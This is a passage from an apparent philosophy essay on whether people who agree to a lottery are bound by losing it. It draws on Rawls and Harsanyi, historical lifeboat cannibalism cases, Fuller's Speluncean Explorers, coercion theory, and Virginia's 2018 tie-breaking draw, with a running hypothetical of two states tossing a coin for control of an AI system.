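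Rawls concludes that the parties would refuse any principle that might sacrifice their basic liberties for larger benefits to others. He argues similarly that someone who let the majority faith suppress the others, because she would probably belong to it, would show that she did not take her religious convictions seriously. That is uncomfortable for B, which says it cannot accept the end of its settled way of life but agreed to an even chance of it.

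Harsanyi reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. He argued in the 1950s that an impartial person should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, and that a rational person in that position would choose whatever gave her the highest expected utility. She should accept a small risk of a terrible life if it came with a large enough improvement in her prospects.

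Suppose a party can have 20 for certain or take a gamble that is worth 30 if it wins and −970 if it loses its freedom. If p is the probability of losing, the gamble is worth

30(1 − p) − 970p = 30 − 1,000p

This is more than 20 whenever p is below 1%. Harsanyi would therefore accept a one-in-200 chance of losing freedom, and the figure of −970 already includes how much the party dreads that loss. Rawls would refuse if he thought the loser could not honestly promise to live with the result.

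In a 1975 article, Harsanyi attacked Rawls for relying on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He imagined someone in New York who can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago for the better job. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires her to take the dull job. This is a very good objection to maximin as a general guide to life. It is weaker against the argument about strains, because a passenger who dies in a crash has no promise left to keep, whereas a person who gambles away her freedom must keep her side of the bargain every day.

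A defender of Harsanyi can say that the calculation already includes those days. If losing would be unbearable, its utility is very low, and if losers would rebel, the parties should count the harm of rebellion too. This accounts for the misery, but I doubt it accounts for good faith. An expected-utility calculation can favor borrowing money that the borrower could never repay if her business failed. But if she tells the lender that she will repay whatever happens, she deceives him, even if her calculation is correct.

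The argument about strains is also limited. It gives B a reason not to sign, but that is not a reason to release B once it has signed and lost. A can reply that B shouldn't have signed if it could never have kept its word. This reply is weaker if A's envoys would have resisted just as fiercely after losing, because then neither side promised in good faith.

### A draw that leaves the loser something

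The figures below extend the earlier illustration, in which winning was worth 30 and racing was worth 5. Suppose the states consider guaranteeing the loser at least 6. The winner might have to give up only 6 to provide this, or it might have to give up 8 because the guarantee makes the AI less useful to the winner.

| Terms | Winner gets | Loser gets | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 30 | 0 | 15 |
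| Minimum of 6, costing the winner 6 | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| Minimum of 6, costing the winner 8 | 22 | 6 | 14 |

Harsanyi would be indifferent between the first two sets of terms and would reject the third, since it lowers both states' prospects by 1. Rawls's argument favours the third despite that loss. If B lost with no minimum, it would gain by breaking its word, as Bob would after the red cake, but with a minimum of 6 it does better by keeping the agreement than by racing. Rawls later allowed, in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), that a minimum covering people's essential needs might keep the strains tolerable even in a society that otherwise aimed at the highest average utility. So the argument supports a guaranteed minimum much more clearly than it supports equal shares.

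The minimum also gives A a better answer to B's complaint about losing. With a minimum of 6, A can point out that B is better off after losing the toss than it would have been in a race, whereas otherwise A could defend the toss only by citing the chance B once had. The economist Sugden makes a comparable argument about markets, which he thinks can benefit citizens in general only if social insurance partly compensates people for both brute luck and bad option luck.

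Anderson argues that a guaranteed minimum should secure particular kinds of goods, not a general level of welfare. She imagines a careless driver who injures her leg in a crash that kills her son. The driver may suffer far more from his death than from the leg, but society owes her treatment for the leg and no compensation for her grief. B might receive a yearly payment worth 6 and still have no protection if A's AI took over B's courts or power grid. However large the payment, B would then be under A's control. To answer a complaint about standing, the minimum would have to include some protected powers, such as a veto over uses of the AI inside B's territory.

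These powers matter even more if the loser can never reopen the result. A might use the AI to make resistance impossible, and would then no longer need B to keep its word. That would remove A's practical worry about the strains of commitment but make Mill's worry worse. B's obedience wouldn't show that it found the terms bearable, because B couldn't disobey. If the loser's powers are protected, B can still object and have its objections make some difference, even though the draw is permanent. Otherwise, B's consent on the day of the toss has to justify everything that happens afterwards.

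Even a generous minimum does not show that the terms were fair. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, Hyams (2019) describes a woman who stays in a county with rare earthquakes because moving would be costly, then loses her home in one. Hyams notes that guaranteeing her a decent life would answer only part of the objection. Even if she had lost much less, it would seem wrong to hold the choice against her, because of the options she had. Similarly, a minimum of 6 would not answer B's earlier complaint that A refused to divide the AI. But Hyams doubts that anyone has adequately explained why choices should count only when the options were reasonable, so B's complaint needs more support than the earthquake example.

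Some draws also cannot guarantee the loser a minimum. When people draw lots to decide who will die, nothing can be set aside for the loser.

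## Lots in a lifeboat and dice in a cave: desperation, threats and withdrawal

In November 1820 a sperm whale rammed and sank the whaleship *Essex* in the Pacific, and its twenty men took to three small boats. By February the four men still in the captain's boat were starving, and they drew lots to decide which of them the others would kill and eat. The lot fell on Owen Coffin, a teenage cousin of Captain George Pollard. They drew again to decide who would shoot him.

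Owen Chase, the first mate, published an account within the year. He wrote that Coffin met his fate with fortitude, but Chase had been in another boat and was repeating what he had heard. Pollard later told a missionary that he had offered to shoot anyone who touched Coffin, and that Coffin replied that he liked his lot as well as any other. If Pollard's story is true, Coffin agreed both before he knew the result and afterwards, when his captain offered him a way out that few losers get. But the only two men from the draw who lived to describe it had survived by eating him.

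The legal historian A. W. Brian Simpson describes other draws that give more reason for doubt in *Cannibalism and the Common Law* (1984). In 1835 the captain of the *Francis Spaight* made only the ship's boys draw, saying that they had no families to support. In the winter of 1765–66 the crew of the *Peggy* told their captain that the lot had fallen on an enslaved African man on board, and the captain suspected that they had not drawn honestly. A draw made a killing look fairer, so survivors had a reason to report one whether or not it had taken place, and the person best placed to contradict them was dead.

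### Lots that nobody drew

Two courts later discussed lots in cases where nobody had drawn any. In 1841 the ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg. Forty-one people crowded into a leaking longboat, and the following night the crew, on the mate's orders, began throwing passengers overboard to keep it afloat. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), one of the sailors stood trial for killing a passenger named Askin. The prosecutor said that the crew had sacrificed 16 people "without notice or consultation, or lot". The defence replied that nobody could organise a lottery at midnight in a sinking boat, and that lots would have separated the married couples the sailors had kept together.

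Justice Baldwin told the jury that sailors have a duty to protect passengers, so any sailors not needed to work the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing a passenger. He said that people in equal positions who saw disaster coming and had time to prepare should consult each other and draw lots. He could think of no other way to treat people with equal rights equally. If the loser resisted, he said, the others could use force. The jury found Holmes guilty, and he received six months in prison and a $20 fine.

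Baldwin's remarks about lots did not decide the case, but they are the closest it comes to a defence of binding the loser. He relied mainly on fairness. He asked for consultation but did not say that everyone had to agree, and he did not discuss anyone who refused to draw. Under his rule about sailors, even an honest lottery between a passenger and a spare sailor would wrong the passenger, because the sailor owed it to him to take the risk.

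*The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) concerned three men and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker, adrift in an open boat more than 1,000 miles from land. On the nineteenth day Thomas Dudley proposed drawing lots. One of the men, Brooks, refused, and nobody asked Parker. That same day Dudley and Stephens talked about their families and suggested it would be better to kill the boy. Dudley killed him the next morning with Stephens's assent. Brooks dissented again but ate with the others. A passing ship picked up the three men four days later.

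Lord Coleridge, giving the court's judgment, held that this was murder. He described an American case, apparently *Holmes*, as requiring a vote by ballot on who should die, and called that reasoning "somewhat strange". But Baldwin had recommended drawing lots. The difference matters a good deal to the weakest person in the boat, because three hungry men could vote to kill a sick boy, while a fair lottery would give all four the same chance of dying.

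Coleridge also asked who was to judge whether the necessity had arisen, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. A lottery avoids the comparison by giving everyone the same chance, but it doesn't settle who decides when to hold one, and Brooks disagreed with the others about that. By refusing, he waived nothing, but he also ended the only proposal that would have given Parker the same chance as the men.

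### Dice in a cave

Unlike these cases, the fictional one in *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (Fuller, 1949) involves a person who agreed to a draw and then tried to back out. Fuller writes as five judges of an imaginary supreme court. A landslide traps five members of a caving society. On the twentieth day they reach their rescuers by radio and learn that getting them out will take at least ten more days. A doctor sees little chance that they will live that long without food. One of them, Roger Whetmore, asks whether they would survive if they ate one of their number, and the doctor reluctantly says yes. Whetmore then asks whether they should draw lots, but nobody at the camp will answer him.

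Whetmore proposes that they throw dice, which he happens to have with him. The others are reluctant at first but agree after much discussion of the mathematics. Before anyone throws, Whetmore announces that he is withdrawing because he would rather wait another week. The others accuse him of breaking faith and carry on. One of them throws the dice for him and asks whether he objects to the fairness of the throw, and he says he does not. The throw goes against him, and they kill and eat him on the twenty-third day. His extra week would have ended on the thirtieth, the earliest day the engineers had given for a rescue, and the rescuers broke through on the thirty-second.

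Whetmore gave up nothing by proposing the dice. Someone who makes an offer can normally take it back until someone else accepts it, and Handy, one of Fuller's judges, says mockingly that he is disappointed nobody asked whether Whetmore had revoked an offer in time. But the others had accepted before Whetmore withdrew, so he had done more than make an offer.

Whetmore had probably both promised to take part and given the others permission to kill him if he lost. A person can usually withdraw this kind of permission at any time. A woman who has promised her brother a kidney can still refuse on the morning of the operation, and her promise doesn't entitle the surgeon to go ahead. A promise is harder to escape, because the person who made it can't cancel it alone. Whetmore could therefore withdraw his permission, though doing so would break his promise. His companions were entitled to be angry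 with him, but not necessarily to kill him.

The other four could have thrown the dice among themselves and left Whetmore out of the meal. With four players instead of five, each man's chance of dying would have risen from 20% to 25%. That is a real harm, and Whetmore had caused it by raising their hopes. Refusing to feed him would have been harsh, but it would at least have matched what he had done, since he would have lost the benefit of a risk he declined to share.

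Whetmore's answer about the throw is the best evidence that he rejoined the agreement, since he could have said instead that the throw had nothing to do with him. But he was asked only whether it was fair, and he could think the dice honest without agreeing to let them decide anything. He was also one man facing four who had just ignored him. At most, then, he gave up any complaint that the others had cheated. We would have better evidence if someone else had lost first and Whetmore had been ready to eat, because a person who intends to benefit from the draw if he wins cannot easily claim to have withdrawn from it.

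### Foster and Tatting

Justice Foster would acquit the four survivors. He argues that law depends on people being able to live together, so the ordinary law stopped applying once the explorers could live only by taking a life. In his view, they had returned to a state of nature and had to draw up a new charter of government, which they did by agreement and at Whetmore's own suggestion. He adds that the state's power to hang people also rests on an agreement among its founders, so he sees no reason to demand a better basis for the explorers' power to kill.

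Foster says nothing about the withdrawal. Justice Tatting points this out and says that Foster's code of nature makes the law of contract more fundamental than the law of murder. Under that code, a man could make a binding agreement to let his friends eat him, and they could enforce it by violence if he changed his mind. Tatting then imagines that Whetmore had a hidden revolver and shot the others as they came at him. If they were acting within their rights, Whetmore could no more plead self-defence than a condemned prisoner who strikes the executioner, a result Tatting finds intolerable.

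The revolver is a good test, but Foster could avoid Tatting's conclusion by borrowing from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that promises made from fear can bind, even a promise to pay a robber a ransom, but that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. On this view, Whetmore could have validly agreed to throw the dice and still have been free to resist when he lost, even if the others had permission to attack him. Baldwin's view in *Holmes*, by contrast, requires the loser to submit.

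It is also unclear how much Foster's argument depends on the agreement. Pomona College's *Speluncean Explorers I*, a set of class notes, distinguishes two readings. He may mean that there is no law where people cannot all survive, or that the explorers' agreement was their law. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019) gives a good counterexample to the first. People waiting for scarce organ transplants can't all live either, but the law still forbids them to kill each other to move up the list.

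One commentator considers the dispute about the cave agreement irrelevant, because Foster needs to show only that the ordinary law did not apply. That may be right about the verdict, but Foster plainly thinks the dice and the agreement made the killing more acceptable, even though the four could have killed Whetmore without throwing dice if no law applied.

Foster also points out that ten workmen died trying to reach the cave. If it was acceptable for ten people to die to save five, he asks, why not one to save four? But nobody set out to kill the workmen, and any of them could presumably have quit after the first landslide, whereas Whetmore's companions did not let him withdraw.

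The other judges hardly discuss what Whetmore agreed to. Truepenny and Keen would uphold the convictions because the men willfully took a life, though Keen says he would pardon them if he were the head of government. Handy would let them off, largely because about 90% of the public wants him to. Tatting cannot decide and withdraws from the case. That leaves the court evenly divided, so the convictions stand.

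### Backing out

The case for a right to withdraw is strongest before the draw. Someone who leaves then does not know whether he would have won, so he gives up his chance of winning along with his risk of losing. He may also have learned something since he agreed, or thought harder about what losing would be like. If the agreement involves his body, a right to change his mind is his last protection.

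The argument against a right to withdraw is that it makes agreements less useful to everyone. If state B could leave at any time before the coin toss, it could wait until state A had made political commitments at home and then demand better odds. Even an honest party might hesitate to prepare for a draw that the other side could cancel on the morning it was due. A fair compromise would let B leave before the toss but require it to compensate A for the losses its withdrawal causes.

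After the draw, A has a much stronger case, because B would be escaping a risk that A really ran. If either side could return to racing after losing, the toss would be worth no more than the race it was meant to prevent. The loser has already received what it bargained for, a real chance of winning.

This argument seems right about most stakes. If Whetmore had gambled his house and lost, he should have handed it over. The argument is less convincing about his life, because a person can be at fault for breaking a promise without others gaining a right to kill him. Control of an AI lies somewhere between a house and a life. A can take control without touching anyone in B, so the analogy with the cave is far from exact, but it becomes closer as the AI takes over more of what B's citizens need to govern themselves, which gives B a better case for being allowed to resist.

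Reliance can change what a party owes if it withdraws, even before the toss. Suppose A shuts down its backup system after signing, as the agreement requires of both sides, and B announces the next day that it is leaving. A can't rebuild its system for two years. B now owes A a remedy, such as payment or a delay, and if neither could restore A's position, B may have to go through with the toss. The cavers had relied on Whetmore much less. As far as Fuller tells us, they had spent some time and effort on the mathematics, and they could have gone on without him at slightly worse odds.

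### Threats and offers

Whetmore's companions might say that hunger forced all of them into the agreement equally. Philosophers usually distinguish a threat, which makes someone worse off for refusing, from an offer, which makes her better off for accepting, though people often call any such pressure coercion. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) uses this distinction, which requires a baseline for judging whether someone is worse or better off.

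The baseline could be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave-owner who beats a slave every day and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines differ, we should use whichever one the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which makes the slave-owner's proposal a threat.

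Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), argues that a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves her no reasonable alternative to accepting and is wrong to make. A robber's demand for money at gunpoint meets both conditions. A surgeon's offer to remove a tumour may leave the patient no reasonable alternative, but it isn't coercive because there is nothing wrong with making it.

A sea rescue case is harder to classify. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were in danger of colliding in a storm, and the master of a tug refused to send a rope unless he was paid £1,000. The ships' side agreed, but an English court later set the bargain aside and awarded £200. It is debatable whether the tug's master made a threat, since he had not caused the storm and was not obliged to work for nothing. But the ships clearly needed to be able to hire a tug. The court's award still made rescue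 worthwhile, without the part of the price that exploited the danger. Similarly, the loser of a draw may be right that the terms were extortionate but wrong that there was no agreement.

### No acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti, in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), judges whether a choice is voluntary by the chooser's motive rather than by anyone else's conduct. In her view, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. She imagines Daisy, who is free to leave her city and longs to go, but stays involuntarily because she would die in the surrounding desert. An electrified fence would stop Wendy from leaving her own city, but she stays voluntarily, since she loves the place and has no wish to leave.

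Coffin presumably drew lots in the lifeboat because everyone would otherwise have starved. On this view, his choice was therefore not voluntary, even if nobody threatened him and he never complained. The same would be true of the other three men, including those who won, and of B, if B signed only because it expected to lose a race and could not bear the result.

The obvious objection is that desperate people need to be able to consent. Suppose a patient will die within months unless she has an operation that kills one patient in five, and she agrees to it because she has no acceptable alternative. If that made her consent invalid, no surgeon could operate on her, and the people who most need help would be unable to authorise it.

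Olsaretti need not accept that conclusion. She is mainly concerned with whether a choice can make it just for someone to bear the burdens that follow, and a choice might fail to do that while still giving a surgeon permission to operate. If the operation leaves the patient disabled, the surgeon did not wrong her by operating, but her consent doesn't settle who should pay for her care. It would be callous to tell her that she must pay because she chose the surgery.

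The patient also differs from B because she gives permission without binding herself, and she may change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. Her case shows that desperate people can permit things, but to defend an irrevocable draw, A needs an example in which they bind themselves, such as an agreement to pay for a rescue at sea or a loan to a failing business. Nobody would rescue ships or lend money for long if the other side could always cancel afterwards. But these agreements usually concern money, and courts can adjust the price.

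Hyams gives another reason to doubt that a choice counts only when the chooser has a good alternative. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne described a case that makes this condition plausible, in which a man struck by lightning could have lain flat on the ground, but it would be absurd to hold it against him that he didn't. Vallentyne also imagined someone who can either get an education and live a wonderful life or become a drug addict and live a terrible one. The education is her only reasonable option, yet her choice of it still seems to count. So perhaps the condition should be that at least one option was reasonable, which can be the one she chose.

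Hyams rejects even that version, saying his objections also apply to Olsaretti's condition. He imagines a worldwide famine in which nobody has a good enough option, however wisely they act. If choices made without a good enough option never counted, we would have to even out the results of every choice, including foolish ones. Hyams thinks scarcity gives us even more reason to make people bear the consequences of their bad choices.

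This is a good point about someone who wastes food during a famine, but it doesn't help the winners of a lifeboat draw very much, because Coffin did not choose badly. If drawing lots gave each man his best chance of living, Coffin's choice made him no worse off on average, and he died because of how the lots fell. Hyams distinguishes between the expected loss from a choice and the luck that follows it, and his famine argument concerns only the expected loss.

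### The least risky option

Luck egalitarians need a way to handle cases like Coffin's. Dworkin's definition of option luck is easy to apply when a person could have stayed safe, but much harder when she could decline one danger only by accepting another, like the farmer who had to choose between a 75% risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to a flood.

Martin Sandbu proposed in 2004 that we compare the option a person chose with the least risky one she had, and count only the extra risk as chosen. If the farmer risks the cold, he adds five percentage points to a 70% danger that he could not avoid. One simple way to divide the loss is in proportion, which would make 5/75 of it, or about 7%, option luck and the rest brute luck. If he had risked the flood instead, all of his loss would be brute luck, because he had no safer option.

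The result for B depends on how risky its fallback is as well as how much it is worth. In the earlier figures, winning was worth 30 and racing was worth 5. Suppose racing gives B a one-in-six chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The race then carries about an 83% risk of total loss, compared with 50% for the toss. The toss is B's least risky option, so if B loses, its whole loss is brute luck. But if racing would certainly have given B a modest system worth 5, B had a safe option. It chose to put that 5 at risk, and on Sandbu's view losing it counts as option luck.

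In an intermediate case, where racing carried a 40% risk of total loss, choosing the toss would have raised B's risk by ten percentage points, to 50%, so a fifth of its loss would count as chosen.

These calculations are seriously limited because they take B's options as given. If A could have offered to divide the AI but refused, the toss may be B's least risky option only because A removed a safer one. Sandbu acknowledged that his view needs a separate theory of which sets of options are reasonable to face, and that this theory can't come from equality alone. Without that theory, we can say that B had bad brute luck, but not whether A wronged B by leaving it with those options.

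The view also does not void the agreement. If B's loss is entirely brute luck, an egalitarian has a reason to compensate B afterwards, but A can still be the rightful winner. Nobody can compensate the loser in the lifeboat, but A could compensate B. On Sandbu's view, B has a good reason to ask for compensation even if B agreed to the toss freely and A behaved perfectly.

### Which race?

Whether B's fear of a race undermines its consent depends largely on who is responsible for the race. Suppose several other countries are building their own systems, and neither A nor B can stop them. A and B will both fall behind unless they quickly agree on what their shared system should do. A proposes the toss. Here A resembles the surgeon, because it did not create the danger and its proposal improves B's prospects. B's consent is valid, though B may still say, like the owners of the two ships, that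 A used the emergency to extract unfair terms.

Now suppose there are no other countries. A tells B that if B does not sign, A will build a system alone and leave B behind. If A would do this because it wants the system and has no other way to get it, A's statement may be only a warning. If A would race only to punish B for refusing, it is making a threat. B's envoys can't easily observe which is true, so they would have to rely on evidence such as whether A had begun building before the talks and whether racing would make sense for A if B's refusal were final.

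A moral baseline may count against A even if A is only giving a warning. If racing would be reckless, for example because neither side would have time to make its system safe, A should not race at all. A is then proposing to refrain from something wrong if B signs. The fact that A fully intended to race does not excuse it, just as the fact that the slave-owner beat the slave every day did not excuse him.

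International law uses a narrow moral baseline of this sort. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted economic and political pressure to have the same effect, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A treaty would therefore be void if B signed it because A threatened to bomb its data centres, but would probably stand if A had threatened to out-build B, even though B might have had just as little choice.

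A may answer that B was threatening to race too. This is a fair reply if the two states had equal prospects in a race, since each then put the same pressure on the other. But if a race would probably have ruined B but only inconvenienced A, then A's threat did much more to produce the agreement.

B may even be weak because it behaved well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating. One of them knows that the other may defect, but cooperates because she doesn't want to exploit him, and ends up worse off when he defects. Her loss is option luck by Dworkin's definition, yet it seems unjust. Suppose B paused its work during the year of talks while A secretly continued. B's fallback would then be worse because of its restraint, so A could not reasonably present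 the toss as a generous alternative to a race that B would lose.

Sometimes the threat comes from a third party. Suppose a powerful neighbour, C, threatens to invade B unless B accepts A's toss, and A knows nothing about the threat. Joseph Millum, in "Consent under Pressure" (2014), argues that an illegitimate threat that controls a person's decision makes her consent invalid, even if the threat comes from someone other than the person receiving her consent. Tom Dougherty's "Why Does Duress Undermine Consent?" (2021) argues that consent is normally invalid when someone attaches a penalty to refusing and the victim can legitimately complain about how that penalty affects her incentives. B can make that complaint about C. The patient with a tumour has no such complaint, because nobody has attached a penalty to refusing treatment, and this helps to explain why the patient's consent is still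 valid.

It would still be hard on A to lose everything because of a threat it knew nothing about. Millum accepts that showing that consent is invalid does not by itself settle what the other party should do. American contract law has a sensible answer. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the victim of a third party's duress can cancel the contract unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and gave something of value or relied materially on the deal. B could therefore cancel if A had known about C's threat, but if A had not known and had already shut down its backup system, B would probably have to keep the agreement and seek redress from C.

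C might also threaten A. Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century judge whom Coleridge quotes in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, considered a man whose attacker will kill him unless he kills an innocent bystander. Hale held that the man ought to die rather than kill the bystander, though he may kill the attacker if he can't otherwise save his own life. Similarly, A's fear of C, however great, gives it no permission over B that B has not given. That fear may explain why A offered B such poor terms, but it doesn't oblige B to accept them.

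### When the AI enforces the toss

Whetmore's companions had to overpower him, and afterwards they had to answer to a court. Baldwin thought that force and later review by a court were both necessary. The others could force a loser to submit, but whoever used force had to satisfy a court later that it had been justified, because nobody may judge his own conduct when it affects other people's lives.

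An AI that enforced the result of the toss could remove the second part. Suppose the agreement requires the system to serve the winner and prevent the loser from interfering. Each side can then sign without worrying that the other will cheat after losing. But if B later claims that the coin was weighted, or that A had threatened B, the system that decides whether B may act on that claim already serves A. Coleridge's worry that the person who profits would also judge the necessity applies here almost word for word.

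How long B can withdraw also depends on when enforcement begins. If the AI takes effect only after the toss, B can withdraw until the coin is in the air. If the AI enforces the agreement from signing, B's last chance to change its mind is at signing, because the AI could toss the coin even after B had announced that it was leaving, as Whetmore's companions threw the dice for him. B's envoys would then need to settle before signing what counts as a withdrawal, what B would owe A for withdrawing, and whether evidence of a threat should stop the toss, because the AI would have no instructions to take later arguments into account.

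A and B could instead agree that the AI will not take sides until an independent tribunal has heard any claim of fraud or duress, with a deadline so that the loser can't delay forever. The winner would have to wait, and both states would have to trust the tribunal. They would also need a mechanism for stopping the AI, one that the winner could not disable. Otherwise the tribunal could rule that B had signed under duress but be unable to give B anything back.

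## Virginia, 2018: a draw that decided control of a legislature

On 4 January 2018, an election official in Richmond, Virginia, drew a name from a ceramic bowl to decide which party would control the lower house of the state's legislature. Nobody's life was at stake, and courts had already heard the candidates' disputes. The day before the draw, the candidate who went on to lose had offered to treat the result as final, but the other candidate had refused.

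### One ballot

Republicans held 66 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates before the election of November 2017. Democrats then gained so many seats that control depended on the 94th District, in Newport News. The Republican incumbent, David Yancey, finished election day 10 votes ahead of his Democratic challenger, Shelly Simonds. Governing reported that a recount on 19 December put her ahead by 11,608 votes to 11,607. Her victory would have split the House 50 to 50. Republican leaders conceded and promised to share power.

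The Washington Post's *A court rules against Shelly Simonds one-vote victory* describes how that changed overnight. During the recount Kenneth Mallory, a civics teacher whom Yancey's side had picked as an official, found a ballot with both candidates' bubbles filled in and an extra mark through Simonds's. He thought it was a vote for Yancey, but his Democratic counterpart disagreed, and they set it aside as invalid. Mallory regretted this and wrote to the three judges supervising the recount. Yancey's lawyers pointed out that the voter had chosen Republicans in the other races, and on 20 December the judges counted the ballot for Yancey.

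That tied the race at 11,608 votes each, according to the official result relayed by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP, 2017). Some reports gave 11,607 each, which does not fit the recount. State law required the elections board to break the tie by lot. Simonds asked the judges to reconsider, and they refused on 3 January.

That day Simonds proposed that neither candidate challenge the result of the draw. The Augusta Free Press' *Simonds calls on Yancey to accept results of drawing* reports that she disagreed with the judges but said the district deserved a representative when the session opened on 10 January. She also said a second recount would be costly and not in the district's interest. Yancey declined, citing "due process", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House*.

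The next morning the board's Republican vice-chairwoman stirred two film canisters in the bowl, and its Democratic chairman, James Alcorn, pulled out Yancey's name. This gave the Republicans 51 seats to the Democrats' 49. Simonds, who had come to watch, told reporters, "At this moment, I am not conceding" (CNN, *Republicans win 'lot draw' for Virginia House seat*). She conceded six days later, about 45 minutes before the session began. In a message, she said she saw no legal way forward and wanted the district to have a representative that day (WTOP, *Democrat Simonds concedes tied Newport News race*, 2018).

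### An offer that nobody accepted

Simonds's offer did not bind her, because she had offered her promise in exchange for Yancey's and he refused. She never promised to accept the draw whatever he did.

The exchange mattered because, as the philosopher Tim Henning observes in *From Choice to Chance*, a lottery gives someone a 50% chance of a good only if the favourable outcome has a 50% chance and people then let the result settle who gets the good. In 2015 candidates for a seat in Mississippi's legislature drew straws to break a tie, and the Republican-controlled chamber soon overturned the Democrat's win. The draw may have been fair, but the Democrat's real chance of keeping the seat was less than 50%.

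Simonds had a similar problem. If Yancey won and she conceded, the Republicans would have a majority of 51 to 49. If she won and he asked for another recount, the seat would probably still be empty on opening day, and the Republicans would have a majority of 50 to 49. According to the Monitor's report, that was enough to choose the speaker and assign committee seats. The draw gave each candidate an even chance of being named the winner, but it would give the Democrats an even chance of a divided House on opening day only if Yancey agreed to accept defeat. He refused, which made the draw worth less to them.

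Once he had refused, he could hardly complain that she kept her options open too. Her stated reasons still applied after the draw, since another recount would burden the district just as much, and they were good reasons to concede, which she eventually did. But having good reasons to concede did not mean she had promised to. If an offer of mutual restraint bound the person who made it even after the other side refused, it would be unwise to make one.

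### Standing for office under the law

Simonds had made no promise, but her opponents could still appeal to the law. The Code of Virginia's *Determination by lot in case of tie* (2011) required the board to hold the draw publicly and give the candidates reasonable notice, but allowed it to go ahead if they stayed away. Yancey did not attend, and the draw still made him the certified winner. The section also let the loser petition for a recount. Alcorn said it was an open question whether this applied after an earlier recount, and that a judge would have to decide. Simonds did not break a promise or a rule by waiting six days.

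She may also have agreed to the draw long before, by standing for office under a law that broke ties this way. Philosophers call this tacit consent, which a person gives through conduct instead of words. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people tacitly consent to obey a government even by travelling on its roads. David Hume answered in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country does not consent to its government by staying, just as a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

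Hume's reply is weak when applied to a candidate. Simonds chose to run, could have found out the rules, and could have stayed out without losing anything she was entitled to. She presumably would have taken the seat if Alcorn had drawn her name. If tacit consent exists at all, running for office is a good example of it. Her decision to run adequately answers her remark, reported in WRAL's *Virginia Official Pulls Republican's Name From Bowl to Pick Winner*, that it was sad for the contest to end in a game of chance.

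Candidates' agreement to the draw may limit what they can complain of, but the board's authority to hold it came from the statute. In 2020, an election for the last seat on the town council of Scottsburg, Virginia, ended in a 12–12 tie between a candidate and a write-in who had not run and did not want the job. According to Virginia Places' *What Happens If the Vote Ends In a Tie*, officials put the write-in's name in the hat anyway because the law required a draw. They drew the other name.

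Tacit consent also covers no more than the rules in force. Simonds agreed to run under a law that provided for lots, recounts and courts, so she kept whatever rights to challenge the result that law gave her. The voters are in a different position, since a tie-breaking rule can decide who governs people who never ran for anything. (What anyone owes to losers who never agreed is the subject of the vaccine case.)

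### Does agreement make a lottery fair?

On one view of lotteries, a draw is fair because the parties actually agreed to it. This would explain why a coin toss settles a quarrel between friends, and why nobody may impose one on a stranger. Burgers rejects this view because it would legitimise procedures that do not fit what a claim is.

Suppose that two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, and one, who is timid, agrees to a draw that gives the other a 90% chance. Her agreement may leave her with no grounds to complain, but it is strange to say that it made the draw fair. Now suppose that she refuses every draw, including one at even odds. If fairness requires her actual agreement, she can make an even draw unfair by refusing it. Yet both patients' claims to the medicine are the same in the two cases. Agreement seems to affect what people may object to more than it affects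 whether the odds are fair. Cohen similarly thought that agreement could make a gambler's loss legitimate without making it fair.

Consent does change the loser's claim, though. In Henning's example, two people with equal claims to a car for the afternoon agree to toss a coin for it. The loser no longer has an equal claim, and he violates the agreement if he protests. Henning calls this a consensual gamble. It changes people's claims instead of satisfying them, which is why the agreement is needed. If one of them tossed a coin without the other's agreement, winning would not entitle him to take the car.

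Many people who face a lottery never get the chance to agree to it. Henning therefore considers what he calls the ideal consent account, the view that a fair lottery is morally required because it is the only option that everyone concerned has sufficient reason to accept. He applies this account to a rescuer who can reach only one of two castaways, and concludes that the account fails.

Henning argues that if the castaways have a moral duty to accept a lottery, that is presumably because a lottery is fair or because their claims are equal. Those are already reasons for holding the lottery, and the duty to consent depends on them, so that duty cannot be what justifies the lottery. The castaways may instead accept out of self-interest, because each fears a worse chance without a draw. But on the view Henning is attacking, a rescuer who saves someone without a draw does wrong. The castaways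 would then be accepting the lottery to avoid being wronged, which Henning compares to letting someone beat you up because you fear he will otherwise do something worse. Henning also argues that simply preferring known odds to unknown ones may be permissible, but reason does not require it, so this preference cannot show that everyone ought to agree.

Virginia's candidates had a better reason to accept a draw than the castaways, since somebody had to fill the seat and neither would give way. Henning allows that this kind of practical reason may be enough when two people argue over a car. But both candidates could also reasonably have accepted a new election. After Virginia's previous legislative draw, in 1971, even the winner agreed with the loser that there should have been a runoff. In 2018, however, a new election would have left the seat empty when the session opened, which would have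 favoured the Republicans.

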